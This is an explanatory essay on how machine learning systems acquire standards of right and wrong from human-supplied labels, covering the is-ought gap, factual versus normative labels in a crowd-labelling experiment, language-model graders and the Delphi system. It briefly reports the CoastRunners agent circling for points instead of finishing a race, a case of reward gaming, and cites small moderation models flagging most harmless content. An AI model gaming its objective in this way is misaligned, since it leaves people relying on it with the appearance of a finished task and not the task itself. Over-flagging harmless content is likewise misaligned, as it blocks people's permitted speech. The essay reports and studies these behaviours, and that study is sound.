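# Specifying normative judgements for machine learning systems through human-supplied labels

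## Why a learning system needs people to supply its standard of right and wrong

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples, so nobody has to write instructions for every case. Companies use it to screen job applicants and to find posts that break a social network's rules. Both tasks involve judging what is acceptable, and a program has no standard for this until people supply one. They often do so by labelling examples. Someone reads an example and attaches an answer to it, and the program learns to give the same answer to similar examples.

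That answer is a *label*. The person who gives it is an *annotator*, who may be a crowd worker paid by the item, an employee, an expert or a volunteer. Annotators work from a *guideline*, a set of written instructions and definitions. The example from here on is an invented post: "The machines in Ward 5 flip votes, so don't bother turning up." A social network wants a program that sorts posts like this one into "violation" and "no violation". A trained model that sorts items into categories is a *classifier*.

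### Examples, labels and loss

The usual method is supervised learning. *Machine Learning* (2018), a textbook, pictures an "instructor (or supervisor)" who hands over examples with known labels. Write x for a post, y for its label (1 for a violation, 0 for none) and f for the model, which turns any x into a guess f(x). Training also needs a loss function ℓ, a number for how bad it is to guess f(x) when the label is y. Over n labelled examples the average loss is

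(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

and training means adjusting the model until this average is as small as possible. The technical name, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains at length, is empirical risk minimisation.

Suppose the classifier gives the Ward 5 post a 0.9 probability of being a violation. Under the common logarithmic loss, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if the annotator wrote "violation", and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if the annotator wrote "no violation". Training pushes the model towards the annotator's answer, and the formula has no term for whether that answer is right. If a programmer swapped every "violation" and "no violation" label, training would produce a classifier that gave the opposite answers with the same average loss, and the training charts would not reveal the swap.

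Testing doesn't show whether the labels are right, because developers hold back some labelled examples, count how often the model matches them, and treat those labels as correct. Labels used this way are called *ground truth*, wherever they came from. Horne, in *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?*, observes that many detectors of false news have surprisingly high reported accuracy on their test sets. But before anyone could measure that accuracy, somebody had to draw the line between good and bad content. They might label single claims as true or false, or whole articles, or whole outlets as reliable or unreliable, and they often left out the cases that nobody was sure about.

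When annotators disagree, the model learns the proportion who chose each label. If 60 of 100 people call a post a violation, the model minimises its average logarithmic loss for that post by predicting a 0.6 probability of a violation. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of a model trained on moral judgements, argues that such a model could at best reproduce the results of a poll of the same population.

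The loss function also encodes part of the standard. Suppose the developers decide that missing a violation is five times as bad as wrongly flagging an acceptable post. If a post has probability p of being a violation, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 5p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system minimizes expected loss by flagging every post with p above one sixth. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be one half. The posts don't determine the five-to-one ratio, so the developers have to choose it by weighing the harm of silencing speakers against the harm of leaving voters misled.

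### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers knew a version of this problem long before there were computers. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers go along for a while with statements joined by "is" and then, without remark, switch to "ought". What he meant is still in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading makes it a rule of logic, that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Other readers think he was saying that people first discover virtue and vice with the help of feeling, and could not do so by reasoning alone. The argument about learning systems needs the rule of logic, whether or not Hume held it:

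1. A classifier's verdicts come from its training data and from its developers' choices of model and loss.
2. The training data are facts about what people did or said, such as "annotator 14 marked this post as a violation".
3. No set of purely factual statements entails a substantive statement about what is right or what ought to happen.
4. So the training data alone cannot establish that any of the classifier's verdicts is right.
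5. Anyone who treats a verdict as right therefore relies on a further premise, itself normative, such as "what these annotators mark as a violation ought to come down".

The third premise includes the word "substantive" because the simpler rule, that no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone, fails on a puzzle the logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that either-or sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion follows from a factual premise. If it counts as factual, then together with the factual premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, it entails the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

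*Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden's (2025) review of Gillian Russell's book of the same title, explains her repair. Russell counts a sentence as descriptive if changing which possible worlds are ideal never changes whether it is true, and as normative if it can. She proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, except where they guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal. Prior's first inference falls under the exception because its claim about tea is enough to make the conclusion true. "This post ought to come down" does not fall under it, so the argument about classifiers still holds.

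Pigden stresses that the proof does not support the idea that value claims are neither true nor false. Russell proves in the same way that nobody can deduce general claims from particular ones, or claims about the future from claims about the past, and no one concludes that there are no facts about the future. Every classifier already goes beyond deduction in this way when it generalises from particular examples to new posts. This relies on the assumption that all the samples come independently from one fixed distribution, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) builds into its definition of a training set. Learning a standard from labels requires one more assumption, which is not in itself an objection to doing it.

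The two assumptions differ in how anyone could find out that they were wrong. A forecast can be checked against what happens on the day. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the only general way to check moral verdicts is to compare them with human judgements, which are often fallible, unless someone produces a formal theory of normative reasoning.

The argument therefore depends heavily on its fifth step. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) consider the obvious candidate for that step, "machines ought to have our values". They accept that it makes the argument valid but reject it because most people cheat a little, and people do not themselves want all the values they observe in others. A second candidate is that the option with the most votes is right. One research group applied this kind of election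 rule to answers from the Moral Machine, a website that has gathered over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. As a counterexample, Kim and colleagues cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which decided by 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the right to vote.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises the general worry that people could be mistaken. Developers who hope to avoid moral questions by learning from human examples still face them when deciding whose examples to use and whether to exclude people who are clearly unethical.

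Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, going along with others, misreading the options or trying to steer the system, and that the recorded choice is the same in every case. He holds that no amount of further behavioural data would show which it was. That seems too strong for some of these cases, since a follow-up question can often distinguish a misreading from a conviction. But more data of the same kind won't show whether the conviction is correct.

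### Rules, records and requested labels

Developers can give a learning system a normative premise in three ways. They can write it down as a rule, let the system infer it from what people already do, or ask people for judgements.

Anyone can read a written rule and object to it, but it is hard to write down what one means. Gabriel retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which developers trained an agent to maximise its score. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A rule for posts can go wrong in much the same way. A ban on the phrase "don't vote" would miss the Ward 5 post but catch a volunteer writing "if they tell you don't vote, ignore them".

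Kim and colleagues still favour explicit principles, but their own example shows how much judgement is still needed to apply one. A man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. Their principle rules out the theft if he could not rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole. He could not, because the shop would install security. But they concede that what a person can rationally believe about shops is an empirical matter that a human has to assess.

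Records of behaviour, such as clicks, user reports and past decisions, are cheap because companies already hold them in bulk. Sometimes they work well as a standard. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which worked because those pedestrians behaved decently. They suggest it would have become a "demon wheelchair" among the jostling crowds of New York. Amazon spent four years on a program to find talent in job applicants' résumés. Kim and colleagues report that it halted the project in 2018 after realising that the program's data came mostly from men and that its predictions favoured male traits.

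The recorded event may also differ from what the developers care about. COMPAS, a program that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, learned from rearrests. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) calls rearrests a biased stand-in for reoffending. User reports have the same weakness. A hundred reports against the Ward 5 post could mean that it alarmed a hundred voters, or that one organised group dislikes its author.

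The remaining option is to ask people for their judgements. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that a program cannot infer people's values from their behaviour without added normative assumptions, and that labelled examples can serve as those assumptions. Many are so obvious that nobody would think to state them, for instance that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry at you and that this is bad. Nobody could write out a full list by hand, but annotators apply most of these assumptions without being told to. Developers can also choose which question annotators answer, which they cannot do when they rely on records of what people click.

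Requested labels can fail too. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), researchers trained a simulated self-driving car to follow utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most total welfare, and included human preferences in the training loop. Past a certain point, the score the system had learned from those preferences levelled off while actual utility, by the researchers' own measure, kept falling. Accuracy recovered once they removed the human feedback. They attribute the drift to noise in the preferences, but also suggest that the model learned ethics as people practise it. Cleaner labels might fix the problem if noise caused it, but would make the gap plainer if people sincerely reject utilitarian driving. The finding comes from a simulation and concerns one moral theory, but it shows that a system can learn from people's answers and move away from the standard its designers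 intended.

### The forms a label can take

The simplest label is a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the Ward 5 post is a violation. A rating records a degree, such as how strongly, from 1 to 5, the post discourages voting. A comparison records which of two items an annotator judges better. For example, if a voter asks a chatbot whether the Ward 5 story is true, an annotator might read two draft replies and pick one. Developers can use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers.

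A written principle, such as "do not discourage people from voting with unsupported claims", specifies judgements indirectly because it covers a whole class of cases. A human annotator or a *model grader* (a language model that scores outputs against written criteria) still has to apply it to each case. Principles can also conflict. Spizzirri remarks that "be helpful and harmless" states the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness but does not resolve it.

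Several annotators usually see the same item, and they don't always agree. *Inter-annotator agreement* measures how often they give the same label, usually with a correction for chance. The correction matters when violations are rare, because two people who each marked 5% of posts at random would still agree on 90.5% of them. *Aggregation* combines several answers into one label, for example by majority. A *soft label* records the share of each answer, such as 60% yes and 40% no. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) records these shares for 32,000 real-life anecdotes on which members of an online community had passed 625,000 ethical judgements. The project belongs to *descriptive ethics*, the study of what people think is right, as opposed to *normative ethics*, the study of what is right.

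A *false positive* is an acceptable item that the classifier marks as a violation, and a *false negative* is a violation that it misses. If 50 of 1,000 posts are violations according to the ground truth, and a classifier flags 60 posts and is right about 40 of them, it has made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its *recall*, the share of violations that it flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A classifier that flagged nothing would still agree with the ground truth on 95% of the posts. We calculate all of these figures by treating the labels as correct.

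### Five questions about one post

An annotator looking at the Ward 5 post could face any of these questions:

- **Is it false?** That depends on the voting machines in Ward 5, about which the annotator probably knows nothing. It also depends on whether "flip votes" means a rigged count or one badly calibrated touchscreen. And only half of the post can be false, since "don't bother turning up" is advice.
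- **Is it political?** It concerns an election but names no party, candidate or policy.
- **Does it discourage voting?** The wording does. Whether anyone would stay at home because of it is a separate matter, and so is whether the author was being sarcastic.
- **Does it break the rule?** A rule against false information on when and where to vote might not reach a claim about how machines count. A rule against discouraging turnout would.
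- **Should it be removed?** Someone might find that it breaks the rule and still prefer a warning notice, or find that it breaks no rule and want it gone.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. If a machine in Ward 5 did record votes wrongly last year, the post may be partly true and still keep people from voting.

A *factual label* records whether some feature is present, such as whether the post is false, political or discouraging. The label is still factual when the feature is vague and annotators disagree about it. A *normative label* records whether something is wrong or forbidden, such as whether the post breaks the rule or should be removed. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people judge differently when asked directly about the violation, so normative labels computed from factual ones may not match the judgements people would make.

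The guideline can also specify whose view the answer should express. Röttger and colleagues call it *descriptive annotation* when annotators are invited to give their own views, and *prescriptive annotation* when they are all asked to apply one view set out in the guideline. If two careful annotators disagree about whether the post is political, both may be doing the job properly under descriptive annotation, but under prescriptive annotation at least one of them has made a mistake or the guideline's definition is incomplete.

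## Asking whether a feature is present and asking whether a rule is broken

Suppose the social network forbids posts that threaten someone, insult a religious group or discourage voting. The cheap way to get training labels is to have annotators answer three factual questions about each post without seeing the rule. If any answer is yes, a line of code labels the post a violation. The Ward 5 post tells people not to bother turning up, so the annotator answers yes to the third question and the code returns a *computed verdict* of "violation". An annotator who has read the rule and decides whether the post breaks it gives a *direct verdict*.

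One advantage of the shortcut is that factual labels stay useful when the rule changes. If the network drops its ban on insults next year, a programmer deletes one condition and nobody has to label anything again. Another is that every verdict comes with a reason. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, splits its judgements into yes-or-no criteria partly because a single overall score hides the reasoning behind it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges criteria one at a time, to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's impression on one point influences their marks on the others. In *NoRA* (2026), annotators of video clips write down 5 to 10 visible facts before concluding what to do, and the instructions tell them to avoid words like "rude" when a plain description would do.

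If a rule is only a list of features, asking about the features and asking about the rule should give the same verdict. According to Zewe in *Study*, MIT's news article on the research, Balagopalan's group was studying how a model can justify its predictions and noticed that people sometimes answered the two kinds of question differently. The group then ran an experiment to find out how often.

### Four invented codes

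Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four short codes. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features.

| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
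| Comments in an online forum | negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

The features came from real dress codes, meal policies and forum guidelines, but none required specialist knowledge or a guess at someone's intentions. The dress code therefore omitted "sexually provocative". Some features still left room for opinion, such as how big a dog must be to count as large.

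Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and let each person work in only one condition per setting. One group answered the three factual questions without seeing the code. If a participant said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation for that participant. The other group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the decision. Because the researchers inferred violations from each person's answers, the results don't depend on the separate problem that majority votes on features and on verdicts can disagree.

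Balagopalan's group calls the first condition "descriptive". They use the word for any question about features, so it covers both kinds of annotation that Röttger and colleagues distinguish, descriptive and prescriptive.

### What the annotators answered

The computed verdicts included more violations in all four settings. For each item, the researchers compared the share of people in each condition whose answers amounted to "violation". The absolute gap averaged about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs.

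Some of that difference is due to chance, because two groups of 20 from the same crowd rarely split in exactly the same way. On an item that divides the crowd evenly, they would differ by 12 or 13 points on average even if both had answered the same question. The signed gap is a better guide because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. It was under 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. In every setting, the researchers put the probability of such a shift arising by chance below 1 in 10,000. That figure is probably too low, because their test compares items and there were far fewer people than labels. For comments, 268 people answered the factual questions and 258 gave direct verdicts. Each person labelled about 150 items, so a few unusually strict people could move the average.

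The researchers also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. With 20 answers per condition, the test detects only large differences, so 12 "violations" against 9 would not be significant. But a test at the usual 5% level can also flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% for comments is not by itself evidence of a gap. The evidence for a gap on comments, the setting closest to the Ward 5 post, is the modest average shift.

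One would expect the gap to be larger for items people disagree about, such as a skirt of middling length, than for clear cases, such as a man in a suit and a buttoned shirt. The researchers called an item contentious if at least 20% of its computed verdicts differed from the rest. Among contentious meals, the share with a significant difference rose to 63%. Comments did not follow this pattern, as 4.9% of those with little disagreement showed a significant difference, compared with 3.5% of all comments.

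The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because the people who read the code knew more about the context, since what counts as high skin exposure differs between a beach and an office. They gave a third group the factual questions plus a hint about the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". The gap to the direct verdicts remained in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the hint made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, where the hint was that the text should be "respectful", the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

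People who gave direct verdicts also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often. So, on the whole, they were less willing to call the amount of fried food on a plate significant, rather than agreeing that it was significant and letting the plate pass anyway.

### Training on computed verdicts

The gap also appeared in trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on computed verdicts and another on direct verdicts, then tested both against direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on computed verdicts were less accurate and produced more false positives.

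The researchers compared the accuracy lost by training on computed verdicts with the accuracy lost through other damage to the training data. Depending on the setting, the loss was similar to that from adding 20% to 40% label noise (wrong answers mixed in among the right ones) or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. A developer could therefore do as well with direct verdicts on half the items, or in some cases a twentieth, as with computed verdicts on all of them. For comments, switching from computed to direct verdicts raised a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, whereas keeping the computed verdicts and using a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%. However, the results for comments varied a good deal between runs, and some of the statistical tests showed no significant difference.

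These models are tiny by current standards and were trained on a few thousand items, so the exact equivalences probably won't carry over to larger systems. The underlying problem should still carry over, because a more capable learner would reproduce the computed verdicts more faithfully, including their extra violations.

The design of the comparison also favours models trained on direct verdicts, because direct verdicts served as the ground truth. A model trained on computed verdicts would presumably have scored higher if computed verdicts had been the test. The loss of accuracy the researchers report is strictly a measure of the difference between two standards, and it counts as error only if direct verdicts are the right target.

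### Unequal costs of error

The same photograph can get a yes to "is this dog large?" and a no to "does this dog break the code?" Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, because a factual error misdescribes the world, while wrongly finding a violation may harm another person.

The calculation that gave developers a one-sixth threshold, when they considered a missed violation five times as bad as a wrongful flag, works for annotators too. Suppose an annotator thinks that an item has a forbidden feature with probability p, and write c_FP and c_FN for the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Answering "violation" then has the lower expected cost only if

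p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Here, by contrast, a false positive is worse than a false negative. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold for answering yes would be 0.5, but if a false positive is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. An annotator who gives a dog a 0.6 chance of counting as large would then say yes when asked whether the dog is large and no when asked whether the rule is broken, with the same belief about the dog in both cases.

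A modest change in how much each kind of mistake matters can change many answers. Suppose 20 annotators' probabilities that an item is a violation are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. If they mark a violation above 0.5 under one question and above 0.75 under the other, 16 of them (80%) mark it under the first and only six (30%) under the second. If all 20 probabilities were above 0.9, the answers would be the same under both questions. If this account is right, the gap should be widest on doubtful items, which fits the results for meals well but those for comments badly. The account can also explain why people who gave direct verdicts ticked fewer features, since they were ticking them to justify a verdict they had already reached.

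The error-cost account is still a hypothesis. No one in the experiment stated a probability or said how bad a mistake would be, and Aparna Balagopalan told Zewe that "we didn't explicitly test why this happens". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's article *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* concludes that reasoning about norms is qualitatively different from reasoning about facts, but the data don't show that. If the error-cost account is right, people reason the same way about both and only their threshold changes. A study could test this by asking annotators how confident they are and varying what happens to the offender, say a warning in one group and a ban in the other. If the account is right, the gap between factual and normative labels should grow with the penalty.

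### Two rival explanations

Part of the gap could come from mistakes adding up, because each participant in the factual condition has three chances to produce a violation. If people ticked each absent feature by mistake 5% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of acceptable items would be counted as violations. That is nearly as large as the gap for meals and dogs, and the calculation doesn't depend on any theory about norms. But accumulated mistakes don't easily explain why people in the factual condition ticked individual features more often, unless those in the other condition adjusted their ticks to fit their verdicts.

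But combining features can also have the opposite effect. A meal might have a 40% chance each of having too much sugar, too much fried food and too few vegetables. An annotator with a threshold of 0.5 would answer no to all three questions, and the code would compute "no violation". Yet if the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one feature is present is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Someone judging the whole plate could reasonably call it a violation even with a threshold of 0.75.

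The other rival explanation is that people look past the wording of a rule to its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, use the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to keep out unruly pets. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but does not defeat its purpose, while a naughty pet monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The researchers asked 115 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone in such a story had broken the rule, and both wording and purpose affected the ratings. Computed verdicts capture only the wording, whereas a person deciding whether a huge, placid dog breaks the apartment code may be considering how it would affect the neighbours.

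Purpose alone doesn't imply that direct verdicts will be more lenient, because in the monkey case it favours a stricter verdict. It would imply leniency if codes usually forbid more than their purpose requires, which seems plausible for a ban on all large dogs. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose, while those who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to the wording. Slower annotators might therefore give direct verdicts closer to the computed ones, which is a complication for anyone who pays annotators by the item.

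### Whether the lenient verdict is the right one

Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one crowd platform, which is a limited sample, and that its workers may differ from other annotators. Zewe reports that they wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. Lawyers would make an interesting comparison because they are trained to separate findings of fact from conclusions of law. The researchers also selected images and comments in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of posts, most of which are harmless.

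Judgements under the pet code had no real consequences for dogs or their owners. If people become lenient because they fear harming someone, real penalties should make them more lenient still, and the experiment would understate the gap. But a professional moderator may also have to answer for threats they miss, which would give them a reason to be stricter and could close or reverse the gap. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

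The researchers tested two simpler objections themselves. People often respond differently to the same choice depending on whether it is worded positively or negatively, so the researchers asked some participants whether items *complied* with the code instead of whether they violated it. They also asked some participants about the features before asking for a verdict. Order could have mattered, because an older study had found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. Neither change made a significant difference, but both checks used a subsample and could have missed a small effect.

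The harder objection is that the direct verdicts may be wrong. If the code forbids meals with a significant amount of fried food, an annotator who allows a meal with that much has misapplied the rule. Annotators might also be lenient unevenly, giving the benefit of the doubt to a comment from someone who sounds like a friend but not to one from a stranger.

Balagopalan and colleagues reply that these systems exist to automate the judgements people reach, so people's direct judgements are the natural target. The features were matters of opinion, and there was no measurement of fried food against which to check the lenient group's answers. They add that human institutions often decide first and explain later. Juries usually return a verdict without reporting their factual findings, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. On unfairness, they note that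 the gap appeared for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a protected group is unlikely, and that factual records can be biased too, as rearrest data are.

These replies show that computed verdicts have no special claim to be correct, but they don't establish that direct verdicts are correct. Someone who cites how juries work still has to argue that a content classifier should work like one. The choice seems to depend on what the rule is for. If a network bans posts that give the wrong date for an election, it probably wants the ban to apply whatever an annotator thinks of the author, so a feature check suits it well. If it bans "threatening" posts and relies on readers to recognise a threat, the rule seems to have no meaning apart from the verdicts of people who apply it with care.

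### When a language model does the labelling

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with new annotators. The closest follow-ups are about language models, which now do much of the judging that crowd workers used to do. Developers of these models face the same choice between a list of checks and a single verdict.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) computed verdicts on rules from scores for features. They had GPT-4.1 score posts from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and neutrality of stance, without telling it what rule the scores were for. They then used fixed thresholds to turn the scores into verdicts. For example, a post counted as harmful in intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval, and if its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by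 more than 2. On one moderation dataset, the computed verdicts matched the original human labels 86% of the time for offensive wording, 75% for harmful intent and 70% for usable instructions. Perfect agreement could not be expected, because the original labels mix several criteria.

Zhang and colleagues then treated the computed verdicts as ground truth and scored other models' *direct* verdicts against them, the opposite of what Balagopalan's group did. On offensive wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched only 57% of the computed verdicts for items from Civil Comments, which also supplied the comments for the 2023 experiment. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language, so here the direct verdicts were harsher than the computed ones. They can fairly be called too harsh because the criterion explicitly excused mild and quoted language, but the size of the gap also depends on the researchers'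 choice of moderate thresholds.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the two routes against an independent standard. It used answers that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. When a Claude model gave an overall verdict, it passed 81% of the faithful answers. When it worked through ten checks and failed any answer that missed one, it passed 41%. When it read the same checks as a paragraph and judged them as a whole, it passed 75%. Most of the extra strictness therefore came from the rule that failing one check fails the answer, which has the same structure as "violation if any feature is present". Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good answers would together pass only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰) if their mistakes were independent.

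The more lenient overall verdict caught fewer of the unfaithful answers, 88% against 95% for the ten checks. In a second task, Asgari and colleagues had models grade security reports. They had planted the flaws themselves, so they knew which reports were good. With no checklist, one of the models passed every good report and also every report that left out an important finding. Six checks written by hand for the task passed 96% of the good reports and caught all the flaws. Twelve checks written by a language model passed about 4% of the good reports, mostly because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. An overall verdict can be lenient, and without an independent standard it is hard to tell whether the judge weighed the case or didn't examine it.

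That is a reason to show the judge the specific features and still ask for one verdict, much as Balagopalan's group did in the direct condition. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such grading methods, cites a result that also supports this approach. On tasks where completeness matters, judges who read a whole detailed rubric did better than judges who checked one item at a time.

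Language models don't all share the human tendency towards leniency. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two models judged whether chatbot answers fitted a documented cultural norm. The models disagreed with the human annotators on only 15 and 14 of 105 annotations, but were stricter in 13 and 12 of those cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found one small model that flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, and another that flagged 10% and missed 54%. The first behaves as if missing harmful content were the worse error, and the second as if flagging harmless content were, though nobody chose those priorities on purpose. Instructions help to some extent. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), replacing bare category names with detailed rules made every model flag fewer posts in a random sample.

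Models also differ in how much the question changes the answer. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) described two equally qualified people to six models and asked either who was *likely* to be chosen or who *should* be. The first question calls for a forecast rather than a feature check, so this experiment is related to the 2023 one but doesn't replicate it. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally 55 percentage points more often when asked who should be chosen than when asked who was likely to be, while GPT-5.5 did so 14 points less often. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model can't assume that the model's labels will show the gap found in human labels, or that they will show none.

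Model verdicts are also more uniform than human ones. Nunes and colleagues gave their stories about rules to language models. The models' average ratings closely followed the human ones, but Claude 3 Opus's answers to the same story varied about half as much as people's. Since the human gap was mostly widest on contentious items, a developer who sees only a model's near-unanimous answers may not notice which items those are.

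### Disclosing the question

A company that buys a dataset with the column "discourages voting: yes" usually can't tell whether the annotators were shown a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that anyone who produces a dataset or model publish the wording of the labelling questions and state which normative uses the labels suit. If a model was trained on factual labels, they say, its makers should at least disclose this, describe the test set and warn that the model may do worse at judging violations. The researchers suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice, but because companies reveal so little about their labelling, the researchers could identify only a few examples, including software that checks what people wear on construction sites and software that monitors students during online exams.

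Disclosure would also matter to the people these systems judge. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Balagopalan says that if an algorithm were judging her, she might want to know that it had learned from judgements for people similar to her in a specific way. Angelina Wang, who studies algorithmic bias and was not involved in the research, argues in the same article that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful, rather than users having to show that they are.

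Publishing the question doesn't correct the labels. To do that, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest further training on direct verdicts and, as the simplest step, a test set of direct verdicts for the rule the system will enforce. They describe collecting such verdicts carefully as expensive. It would be for a company with hundreds of rules that change every few months, but it need not be for a single rule. The researchers paid participants about $23,800 for the whole experiment, or roughly five cents per label. At that rate, 20 direct verdicts on each of 500 posts would cost about $500 before the platform's fees.

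## Predicting moral opinion and passing moral judgement

Someone asks a system trained on moral labels whether it was acceptable to publish the Ward 5 post, and the system replies "it's wrong". That reply could be a *poll report* (most annotators called it wrong), a *forecast* (people in general would call it wrong) or a *verdict* (it is wrong).

Labels are good evidence for a poll report, but only about the examples that annotators saw. If nobody labelled the Ward 5 post, the system can at most predict how the annotators would have labelled it.

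A forecast of what people in general think requires annotators who resemble the population, and enough of them. Suppose 40% of a population think some act is wrong, and three people picked at random vote on it. The chance that the majority label is "wrong" is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. A dataset that kept only the majority label would therefore misreport the population's majority view on about a third of such acts, even with random sampling. A verdict on whether an act is wrong also requires a moral premise, however large the sample.

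### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known system built on human-supplied moral labels, and much of the dispute about it concerns whether its answers predicted moral opinion or passed moral judgement. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained it to predict people's ethical judgements of everyday situations. The Allen Institute for AI opened it to the public in October 2021. Users typed a short description of an act and got a short answer. "Helping a friend" produced "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" produced "it's bad". Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

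The answers came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that the team assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, which pairs actions with crowd workers' judgements and rules of thumb. The rest came from short stories with a moral and an immoral action, social media posts marked for offensiveness, and ETHICS, a set of scenarios with clear-cut answers. The team used templates to turn these sources into questions and answers. In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the annotators as mostly educated, white and from the United States.

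The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to reproduce the annotators' answers. They started from a model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get a shock.

Delphi was 92.8% accurate on 1,000 judgements held back from training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reached 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some, while GPT-4 reached 79.5% with none. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not give a model the full ability to predict human moral judgement. But the comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on the collection the test came from and so had learned its phrasing as well as its opinions. In a separate comparison, a model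 trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, reached 86.9%.

The figure also depends on how people graded free-text answers. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority judgement was used. "It's rude" and "it's wrong" could both be plausible answers about the same act.

A model with a high average score can still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but it answered "okay" to torturing a cat "if others don't see it" and to performing genocide "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay and spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors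 to the website also easily obtained racist and sexist answers. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

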